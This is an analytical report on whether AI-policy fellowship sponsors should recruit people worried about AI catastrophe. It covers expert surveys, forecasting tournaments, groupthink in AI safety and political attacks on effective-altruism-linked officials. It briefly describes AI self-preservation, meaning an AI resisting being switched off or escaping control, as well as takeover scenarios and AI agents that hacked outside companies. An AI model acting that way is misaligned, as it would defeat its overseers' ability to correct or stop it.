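Apart from loyalty and effort, a sponsor might prefer worried recruits because their worry could be a sign of understanding. If people who study advanced AI closely tend to end up worried, Tom's fear of catastrophe is a sign that he understands something Helen doesn't. But if people mostly pick up the fear from their friends, it is only a sign of whom Tom knows.

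### What AI experts know and what they fear

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. About two thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry, and fewer than a tenth were AI safety researchers. Respondents rated how far they agreed with nine statements about AI and how well they knew eight technical terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety.

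Their opinions fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

Field reports that 78% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the results table has 77%), and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to about 120%, so at least roughly a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. A sponsor that asked applicants only whether researchers should be concerned would therefore learn very little.

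The respondents who worried least also knew the AI safety terms least well. For example, 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that an AI with almost any goal would find some of the same sub-goals useful, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks were overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Another term was "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew it well, 15% thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes less from disagreeing with the research than from not knowing it.

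But −0.23 is a weak correlation. Familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers (0.23 squared). The correlation also doesn't establish what causes what. Learning why an AI might resist being switched off may make people worry, but people who are already worried may also read more about AI safety and pick up its vocabulary.

Someone's job could also explain both their familiarity with the terms and their worry. Safety researchers use these terms at work, and many presumably chose the work because they were worried. Suppose they average 3.5 on Field's familiarity scale (0 to 4) and everyone else averages 1, with a standard deviation of 1.2 in each group, and that familiarity is unrelated to worry within each group. Given the groups' actual answers on whether the risks are overstated, those answers would still correlate with familiarity at about −0.22 across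 the whole sample. The familiarity figures are invented, but they show that about ten safety researchers could produce nearly all of the link.

One part of the survey could separate cause from effect, because Field randomly gave each person one of four short readings: a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay on dangerous technologies by Bill Joy, a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *Wired* article that did not mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the shift could have been due to chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, so the groups were small. The readings also took only five minutes, whereas the economics course that changed judges' votes lasted two weeks. Testing whether studying AI safety causes concern would require assigning people at random to a longer course and measuring their knowledge and worry before and after.

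The sample also has problems. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship that funded the survey.

Tom's worry is modest evidence that he has come across the AI safety literature, but not that he knows machine learning, because the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with the machine-learning terms. A sponsor can get much better evidence in ten minutes by asking Tom to explain instrumental convergence and give the best objection to it. Asking Helen the same question would show whether she has rejected the argument or never heard it.

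### Four months of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to see whether the two sides could persuade each other. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range predictions, mostly about politics and economics. The rest were specialists in AI, nuclear war, biological threats and related subjects. From June to October, participants made forecasts alone, joined teams, exchanged written arguments and revised their forecasts. They could win prizes for accuracy and for arguments that made other people more accurate.

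Nobody can be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, so for questions about the years after 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters will say. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, notes that the people who scored best on this measure also tended to give lower estimates of the risk. It is unclear whether they were better forecasters, because superforecasters are a fairly small social group who often discuss forecasts with one another, and they earned their higher scores by predicting other superforecasters' answers.

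| Median forecast for 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 3% | 0.38% |

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They think the participants behaved more like people looking for confirmation than people weighing evidence. The participants who worried most about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was, as one would expect of people who mostly talk to others who agree with them.

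Some participants gave more ordinary explanations in the comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). One often waited more than a week for feedback and by then had forgotten their reasoning. They had a dozen teammates, mostly anonymous, whose notes were hard to follow. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

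Another comment quotes the tournament report's finding that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The gap in worry between the groups is poor evidence that expertise leads to worry, because many of the experts belonged to, or had at least visited, a movement in which worry about AI was already common.

A smaller project later brought together people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and people who put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. Neither group moved much towards the other, and they expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

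The two sides in the tournament agreed more about priorities than about probabilities. When the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among threats to humanity, both groups gave the largest share to AI. The superforecasters put nuclear war first only when asked, after the tournament, how they would spend $50 billion if the world were spending nothing on any of these threats. So a person can put the chance of extinction from AI at one in 260 and still want more people to work on it. A sponsor that set a minimum probability for its recruits would turn that person away.

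### How the early forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of these were about AI. Three were about AI scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts, and the fourth was about when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

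| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the MATH test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on the MMLU general knowledge test | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on the QuALITY reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The four results aren't independent, because they all reflect language models improving faster than people expected. The experts therefore deserve credit for something like one good prediction. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns would favour their view of AI by about 65 to 1, but this overstates the evidence because it treats the results as independent.

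Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and neither group beat a simple rule that assumes current trends will continue. The experts did worse on clean energy. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove about 60 times more carbon dioxide from the air that year than the machines actually removed. Different specialists answered the climate and AI questions, but specialists in general may expect faster progress in their own fields, and that expectation happened to be right in AI.

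An earlier experiment suggests that knowledge of the field helped too. From 2021 to 2023, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test scores. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine-learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated the scores at first, but by the second year the researchers had become better calibrated while the superforecasters kept underestimating. The researchers' advantage was domain expertise, which a sponsor can look for without asking candidates about catastrophic risk.

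Forecasters still had trouble keeping up with AI in 2026. In a survey that opened on April 20, the Forecasting Research Institute asked another of its panels how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The record then was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey had closed, the testing group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, which nearly matched the year-end forecasts more than seven months early.

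Events have changed the superforecasters' views more than argument did. The panel asked the same people in mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026 how much AI would change society by 2040. They answered on a ten-point scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters now expect artificial general intelligence slightly sooner than the experts do, in 2047 rather than 2050. If Helen is like them, watching new models for a year may change her mind more than arguing with Tom would.

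### From test scores to extinction

The people who forecast AI test scores more accurately are not necessarily more accurate about extinction. In the tournament, the institute found no link between the accuracy of people's short-run forecasts and how worried they were about the long run. With only 38 questions and such small differences in accuracy between groups, it could easily have missed a modest link.

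There is also reason to expect the link to be weak. Whether AI will cause extinction depends on whether people build very capable AI, whether they lose control of it, and whether that proves lethal. Test scores bear only on the first. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants how likely extinction by 2100 would be if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. The AI experts who answered raised their estimate from 2% to 6%, and the superforecasters raised theirs from 0.225% to 1%. So even if rapid progress persuaded everyone that such systems were coming, the experts' estimate would still be six times the superforecasters', and the gap would widen from under two percentage points to five.

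Experts' estimates of catastrophic risk depend on how fast they assume AI will advance. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI remained a capable assistant until 2030. The estimate rose to 10% if AI matched or surpassed the best humans by then. Superforecasters were slightly more likely than experts to expect a smaller disaster by 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion (70% against 62%).

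A recruit who was right about AI's speed in 2022 has earned some trust in their predictions of what AI will be able to do next. Whether AI will turn on people and whether people could stop it are separate questions, and nobody has much of a record of predicting either. The next large batch of tournament questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts at 9%.

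### The cost of agreement

If a shared risk view is weak evidence of knowledge, a sponsor's main worry about selecting for it should be that the group will miss its own mistakes. Carla Zoe Cremer (2020), then a researcher sympathetic to effective altruism, raised this worry in *Objections to Value-Alignment between Effective Altruists*. People in the movement like to work with those who share their values because they can skip the basic arguments. This saves time at first but does more harm later, because the movement is trying to do something very uncertain and needs people who will notice the mistakes it will make. Cremer argued that a group whose members agree on so much tends to share assumptions that nobody questions, and that deference to a few admired leaders makes this worse.

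Choosing like-minded advisers could lose much of the accuracy gained by averaging their judgements, because averaging only cancels errors they don't share. If each adviser's squared error averages 1 and any two advisers' errors have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* advisers' judgements has an expected squared error of *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*. This is 0.55 both for ten like-minded advisers with a correlation of 0.5 and for two advisers from different backgrounds with a correlation of 0.1. Adding more like-minded advisers would never bring it below 0.5. The tournament showed the benefit of combining judgements, as the median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

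The example assumes that everyone is equally good on their own, but a sponsor's critics may be less capable than its supporters. Cremer's objection is also stronger against agreement about facts than against agreement about aims, because two people who both want to prevent a catastrophe can still check each other's work if they disagree about how likely it is.

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes how the field formed a close community. It examines online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and concludes that these reinforce one another. A student might discover AI risk on a forum, take career advice from people who post there, win a prize for an essay on the subject, and end up writing the research that the next student reads. Each step is reasonable, but agreement between those two students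 is weaker evidence than if they had formed their views independently. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier version of this work among criticisms that the field's ties to effective altruism excluded outsiders' voices. It adds that AI safety has since broadened to include more work on governance and on whole systems.

Physics students also read the same textbooks and compete for grants from the same agencies, but physics is protected because independent researchers repeat its experiments. AI safety may have less of this protection. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) checked ten papers on making AI systems behave as intended and found that none cited an independent test of its central claim. This is a tiny sample, read by one person and not compared with other fields. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their own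 limitations, so the researchers were not hiding their doubts.

### Teams that disagree

In *The wisdom of polarized crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) ran a much larger test of whether disagreement improves work, using millions of edits to Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. They inferred each editor's politics from how much the person contributed to conservative and liberal topics, then compared the political mix of each article's editors with Wikipedia's own rating of the article's quality. Articles edited by a balance of committed liberals and conservatives were rated higher than articles whose editors all leaned the same way. The advantage was greatest for political articles but also appeared for science articles. The mixed teams also argued for longer on the discussion pages and kept more to the substance.

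Nobody assigned the editors at random, so some articles may have attracted both sides because they were already good or prominent. The mixed teams also relied more on Wikipedia's rules, which require editors to cite sources and write neutrally. Without such rules, the same people might have deleted one another's work. A class of fellows could copy the arrangement by having Tom and Helen review each other's draft memos and requiring each to cite evidence the other can check. The Wikipedia result is less relevant to a Senate office with one fellow, where the disagreement has to come from the fellow's colleagues.

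People in AI safety often reply that they disagree about nearly everything. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 of them in 2023 and early 2024. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, while four expected something quite different. Seven found the standard story of an AI takeover at least partly convincing, and two rejected it. Some listed support for the leading AI companies among the movement's mistakes, and others listed its calls for a pause. But several also complained that the movement had too little independent thought.

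McLean chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, which would make the field look more divided than it is. Everyone interviewed was at least somewhat persuaded that AI could threaten human existence, so if they were all wrong about that, the interviews could not reveal it. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) report in *Views on AI aren't binary* that critics see the people who worry about extinction as a cloistered group of mostly affluent, highly educated white men. Bristow and colleagues don't endorse that stereotype, and point out that people on both sides disagree among themselves about open-source models, the race between companies and how soon AI will do most jobs. Selecting for the shared risk view would not by itself produce recruits who agree on policy, but it would remove the people most likely to question whether AI could threaten human existence.

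Debating basic assumptions with colleagues is sometimes a waste of time. In an online discussion about whom Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, should hire, one participant thought it would be frustrating to work every day with people whose basic assumptions were entirely different. This participant preferred colleagues who accepted that superintelligence was possible and likely this century but disagreed about when it would come and what the danger was. They suggested inviting people who didn't share those assumptions for a week, to find out exactly where their views diverged. Another participant wanted more fundamental disagreement, because even ordinary terms such as "alignment" may carry assumptions that insiders no longer notice. A third wanted to recruit at least one person who doesn't believe that AI will cause explosive growth.

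A think tank has a fair reason to want its research staff to share some premises, because a team writing a paper on how to govern superintelligence can't keep stopping to debate whether superintelligence is possible. This reason applies less to the people it asks to criticise drafts. It is a poor reason for a sponsor to want shared premises in a fellow going to Congress. The fellow will work every day with the host's staff, and would save time by sharing their premises rather than the sponsor's.

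### A view that many people now hold

In 2021, when Open Philanthropy counted longtermists in the thousands, a recruit who feared an AI catastrophe had quite possibly learned that fear inside effective altruism. By late 2026 the concern was far more common. In a Quinnipiac University poll near the end of September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In an AP-NORC poll the next month, 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

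The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio had also argued for years that AI could endanger civilisation. In September 2026, while the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism by name, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic issued loud warnings too, as Forlini reported.

Some invented numbers show how this changes what a sponsor can infer. Suppose one applicant in ten is an effective altruist, and nine in ten of those fear catastrophe. If a fifth of the other applicants also fear it, a third of all the worried applicants are effective altruists. If three fifths do, the proportion drops to one in seven. Worry also becomes weaker evidence of knowledge. When hardly anyone worried about AI, a worried applicant had probably read something on the subject, but now he may only have watched the news.

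Being concerned about AI is very different from wanting AI risk to be a policy priority. The Quinnipiac pollsters also asked which worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to do harm, while 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Tom's fear of losing control over AI is therefore less common than the headline figure suggests.

Liberal and conservative Americans have also begun to differ in their concern about extinction. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI could end humanity. Those figures are now 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. If applicants resemble the public, a sponsor that screens for this worry will now tend to pick liberals, even among people who have never heard of effective altruism.

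## What happens when officials are seen as members of a network?

The way a sponsor selects recruits also affects how outsiders see them. Outsiders rarely know what a particular fellow thinks about AI, but they can often find out the fellow's funder and past employers. Since 2023, journalists, senators and Trump administration officials have cited such connections to argue that the effective altruism movement has built a network of AI advisers inside the US government.

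### Horizon's fellows in Congress

Politico made the accusation widely known in October 2023 with *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, majority leader Chuck Schumer's main partners on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted companies to need a licence for advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other current or former fellows worked for two congressional committees and for the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the fellows' salaries.

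Nobody disputed the placements, but it is less clear what the fellows did. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Young's office said its fellow worked mainly on biotechnology and had little to do with AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had mostly worked on the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories and research. The committee had since hired that person full-time.

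Tim Stretton of POGO, the watchdog group that had reviewed sponsored fellows in 2016, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. He saw a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, suspected that Open Philanthropy was using Horizon to hide its connection to the fellows. He compared the arrangement to a hypothetical pro-Israel lobby group paying for foreign policy staff through a foundation that only looked independent.

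Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said the funder had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even in the first year. But in a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy had written that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it did not expect them to hold any particular worldview. That wording is compatible with the denials, but it shows that the funder had people like Ruth and Tom in mind.

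Readers on effective altruism's online forum disagreed about how fair the article was. Several complained that the critics it quoted had ignored years of published argument about AI risk. One reader still thought it reasonable to ask about Open Philanthropy's investments, board seats and family ties. The same reader was 70% confident that Horizon would look no worse than other foundations and companies that advise Congress. Another thought the community had written mostly for people who already agreed with it, and should explain itself to the public.

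### RAND and President Biden's AI order

In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had helped write President Biden's executive order on AI, signed at the end of October. This was a more direct influence than paying a fellow. According to a letter from Senator Ted Cruz published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Politico found that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4. That section required companies building the most powerful AI models to give the government information about their training and safety tests.

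RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that spring for work on AI and biosecurity. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, was prominent in effective altruism, had worked in the Biden White House and had just become a trustee of Anthropic. A spokesperson said RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions, and that strict rules stopped funders from influencing its conclusions. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in writing the order, but that its researchers had given technical advice when policymakers asked for it. These statements and Politico's account could both be true if Matheny left the drafting to others.

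Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, pointed out that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress that September. The overlap suggests RAND may have influenced the order, but it does not show how many of the six would have been included without RAND.

Cruz also accused RAND of helping the Biden administration censor social media, citing RAND's research on misinformation. Academic critics of the same network worried instead that misinformation would be neglected. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that attention to extinction would distract Congress from misinformation, bias and privacy.

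In 2024 Cruz also asked four federal agencies whether they were using privately funded staff to carry out Biden's order. He named Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as funders of such staff. Agencies do not have to report these assignments to the government's personnel office, which the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* gives as one reason for suspicion. Late that year he asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign groups had failed to register as foreign agents, according to the committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*. His main example was GovAI, which is based in Britain.

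### Objections to Paul Christiano

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency in the Commerce Department. In March 2024, the news site VentureBeat reported that NIST staff were angry that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was likely to get a senior job at the institute. At least two anonymous sources said that some employees had threatened to resign. The staff reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity.

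Christiano had once put the chance that AI development would end in doom at 50%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024). His defenders pointed to his expertise. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers that Biden's order had given the institute.

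Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed Christiano head of AI safety in April (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). It is unclear how many employees had objected or whether anyone resigned, and some readers on the effective altruism forum doubted that the anonymous sources worked at NIST. The Federalist (2024), a conservative magazine, called the appointment part of an "infiltration" of government. It also reported Christiano's estimate of "doom" as an even chance of human extinction, though people use the word for other outcomes too.

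### Chip exports to China

After Donald Trump returned to office, conservative media again covered the network, often in connection with limits on selling advanced chips to China. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* dates from around autumn 2025, since it mentions a chip bill, introduced that August, that the Senate had already added to its annual defence bill, and uses the name Open Philanthropy, which the funder dropped in November.

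The GAIN AI Act would give American customers priority over foreign ones when buying the best chips. Its sponsor, Republican senator Jim Banks, had hosted a Horizon fellow. His office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped write the bill. According to Horizon, one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee had worked to support export controls, and another had studied them at the agency that enforces them.

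Effective altruists often favour export controls, but so do many national security hawks, and Banks may have needed no persuading. The Examiner's reporting also gave reasons to doubt that the fellows were a united group. Nine had worked for Republican offices in Congress and six for Democratic ones. A person close to Horizon said that fellows disagreed about export controls and effective altruism, and some had published essays criticising arguments about an AI apocalypse.

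In September 2025, Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* quoted a 2017 speech in which Matheny told effective altruists that even "fairly junior positions" in government could have great influence. An anonymous former Defense Department official claimed that Matheny had since acted on this idea by placing people who shared his fears. The speech is on record, but that official is the only source for the claim about placements. RAND replied that Matheny values a wide range of views and wants to encourage talented young people to enter public service.

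*Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (Washington Examiner, April 2026) describes a further case. While in the Biden White House, Matheny brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET, the Georgetown think tank Matheny used to run, and Buchanan became one of the main architects of the chip controls. Open Philanthropy was CSET's main funder, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, which later urged Trump to keep the controls. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". Georgetown kept paying his salary, but the government reimbursed the university every month. The article acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them, so the connection does not prove that the donor told anyone what to do.

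### Collin Burns and Chris Fall

The Trump administration kept the AI Safety Institute and in June 2025 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and, most recently, Anthropic, to run it. The administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*. MeriTalk, a site that covers government technology, says the Washington Post had earlier reported that officials asked him to resign once the White House realised where he had worked.

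The Commerce Department gave a different account, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). It said Burns was still completing the hiring process when the department "decided to move in a different direction". Commerce did not say why, and the explanation about Anthropic comes from press reports.

That explanation is plausible, because Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Still, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model while the White House would not accept the company's former employee.

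Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after about three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily, according to The Daily Signal's *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (2026). Collins (2026) noted in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* that nobody had given a reason.

Fall's case is a useful check on the idea that neutral credentials protect an official. He had government experience and had served under the same president, and none of these reports links him to effective altruism or an AI company. His credentials probably helped him get the job, since the department praised his "scientific leadership" when it chose him, but he still left. If he left over a dispute about testing AI models, his credentials failed to protect him from politics, but his case has no bearing on the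 question if the reason was family or a better offer. At most, his departure shows that a sponsor cannot count on conventional credentials to keep someone in such a post.

### The campaign of September 2026

In September 2026, several leading figures in AI called for slower development after AI agents had hacked outside companies. Trump called fears about AI a hoax. According to Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, described the ideology behind the push for AI safety as "pretty dystopian".

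David Sacks, a Trump adviser and formerly the White House official in charge of AI policy, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of groups linked to the movement. Fortune (2025) reported that he had already accused Open Philanthropy in November 2025 of buying a global publicity campaign. His evidence was that 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. Those figures do not show that a foundation caused the difference. Sacks also suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had helped start the new debate, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

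A week later, a memo by a Trump political adviser was circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy for *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The adviser named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as one of the people who built the effective altruist network, and accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". Amodei has repeatedly denied belonging to the movement. A source close to the administration told Curi and Caputo that Amodei embodied a "globalist" approach at odds with the president's agenda, and other Trump allies disliked how many Democrats worked at Anthropic.

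Conservatives who want AI regulation have faced similar suspicion. Amy Kremer, a longtime Trump supporter, helped lead Humans First in calling for careful rules on AI. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) asked whether she was, knowingly or not, the conservative face of a movement that effective altruists had launched.

Some of the online hostility may have been paid for. Philip Dowdell investigated this for the watchdog publication Model Republic in *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* He concluded that companies or political groups had probably paid more than 80 influencers to share articles that defended chip sales or attacked "AI doomers". One post was labelled as an advertisement and named a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Most of the others had no such label, so the conclusion about payment is largely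 an inference.

### Do these networks serve AI companies?

Critics on the left have accused the network of distracting Congress from the harm AI already does and of helping the largest AI companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that Congress might act on AI only once before losing interest. If it used that chance on hypothetical disasters, people wrongly denied a loan by an algorithm would get no help.

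RAND's spokesperson replied that analysts can study catastrophic and present risks together. Biden's order gives this some support, because it also warned about fraud, discrimination and lost jobs. But an executive order can run to dozens of sections, while Congress may pass only one AI bill in several years. Neither side offered evidence on whether attention to one kind of risk reduces attention to the other.

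The charge of helping AI companies was partly about money and personal ties. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once shared a home with her brother, Dario Amodei.

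Levine answered that the OpenAI payment was a grant for safety work and that Muehlhauser had no financial stake in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any profits into philanthropy, and in 2025 he moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. The transfer removes most of his personal reason to want Anthropic to succeed, but the charity will have more to spend, including on AI policy, if the shares rise.

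The critics' main policy example was licensing. Raji argued that only a few companies could meet the requirements, so licences would protect those companies from competition. Levine disagreed, saying the rules would apply only to the most advanced models and would burden large companies, not start-ups.

Whether licensing would keep start-ups out depends largely on which models need a licence. Suppose a licence costs $20 million and a company needs one for any model that costs more than $1 billion to train. Most start-ups would pay nothing, and a company that grew large enough to need a licence would see its costs rise by at most 2%. If the threshold were $50 million, the same licence could add 40% to the cost of a start-up's first big model, and Raji's fear would be justified. A slow or biased licensing office could also keep newcomers out, even if the fee were small.

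The companies also disagreed with each other. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to adopt licensing, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Anthropic supported chip controls, but they cost Nvidia sales in China. A fellow who worked for licensing and chip controls would have helped some AI companies and hurt others.

*The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), published in the left-leaning New Republic, made the broader accusation that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified their wealth and power. Even if that is true of some donors, it is weak evidence about the fellows' motives. Someone like Ruth would have joined a fellowship to work on testing rules, whatever her sponsor's donors hoped to gain.

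### What prompted the attacks

| Case | What critics objected to | The person's own view of the risk | Policy at stake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon fellows, 2023 | Open Philanthropy's money and its ties to AI companies | Mostly unreported; Horizon said views varied | Licences for advanced AI | One committee had hired its fellow full-time |
| Paul Christiano, 2024 | Ties to effective altruism; his forecast of doom | Even chance of doom | Testing AI models | Appointed |
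| Horizon fellows, 2025 | The same funder and movement | Varied; some publicly sceptical | Chip exports to China | Many stayed in government |
| Collin Burns, 2026 | Reportedly, his work at Anthropic | Not part of the reported reason | The administration's dispute with Anthropic | Out after four days |
| Chris Fall, 2026 | Nothing reported | Unreported | None reported | Resigned after three months |

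Critics focused on the recruit's own beliefs only in Christiano's case, and he got the job. Horizon's critics usually began with the funder. A sponsor could therefore recruit Helen for her expertise, ignore her opinions, and still see a newspaper describe her as part of a doomsday network.

A funder can attract this kind of criticism even if it has no interest in catastrophic risk. Schmidt's philanthropic organisation had indirectly paid the salary of an official at the White House science office, who by April 2022 was the office's chief of staff. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), written for the privacy group EPIC, said this added to the influence of Schmidt, who had invested heavily in AI companies. Venkatasubramanian thought Open Philanthropy was following "the same playbook". Private money in a government office was enough to cause suspicion, although the talk of apocalypse probably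 made editors more interested in the later stories.

Burns's former employer seems to explain his departure better than opposition to safety testing does. By early May the administration was close to adopting many of Biden's AI policies, according to Fortune (2026). Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* also reported that the administration had become less dismissive of fears about AI. But Burns left before this shift was public, and different officials may have wanted different things.

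The September campaign had more to do with policy. Officials began it just as AI leaders were asking for slower development, and applied the term "effective altruism" to people who had denied any connection with it. Forlini reported that opponents of regulation were using the attacks to discredit wider public worry about AI before it could lead to new laws. A recruit who supports such laws may therefore be given the label without any connection to the movement. Real connections still make the accusation easier to believe, and the memo relied heavily on family and financial ties at Anthropic.

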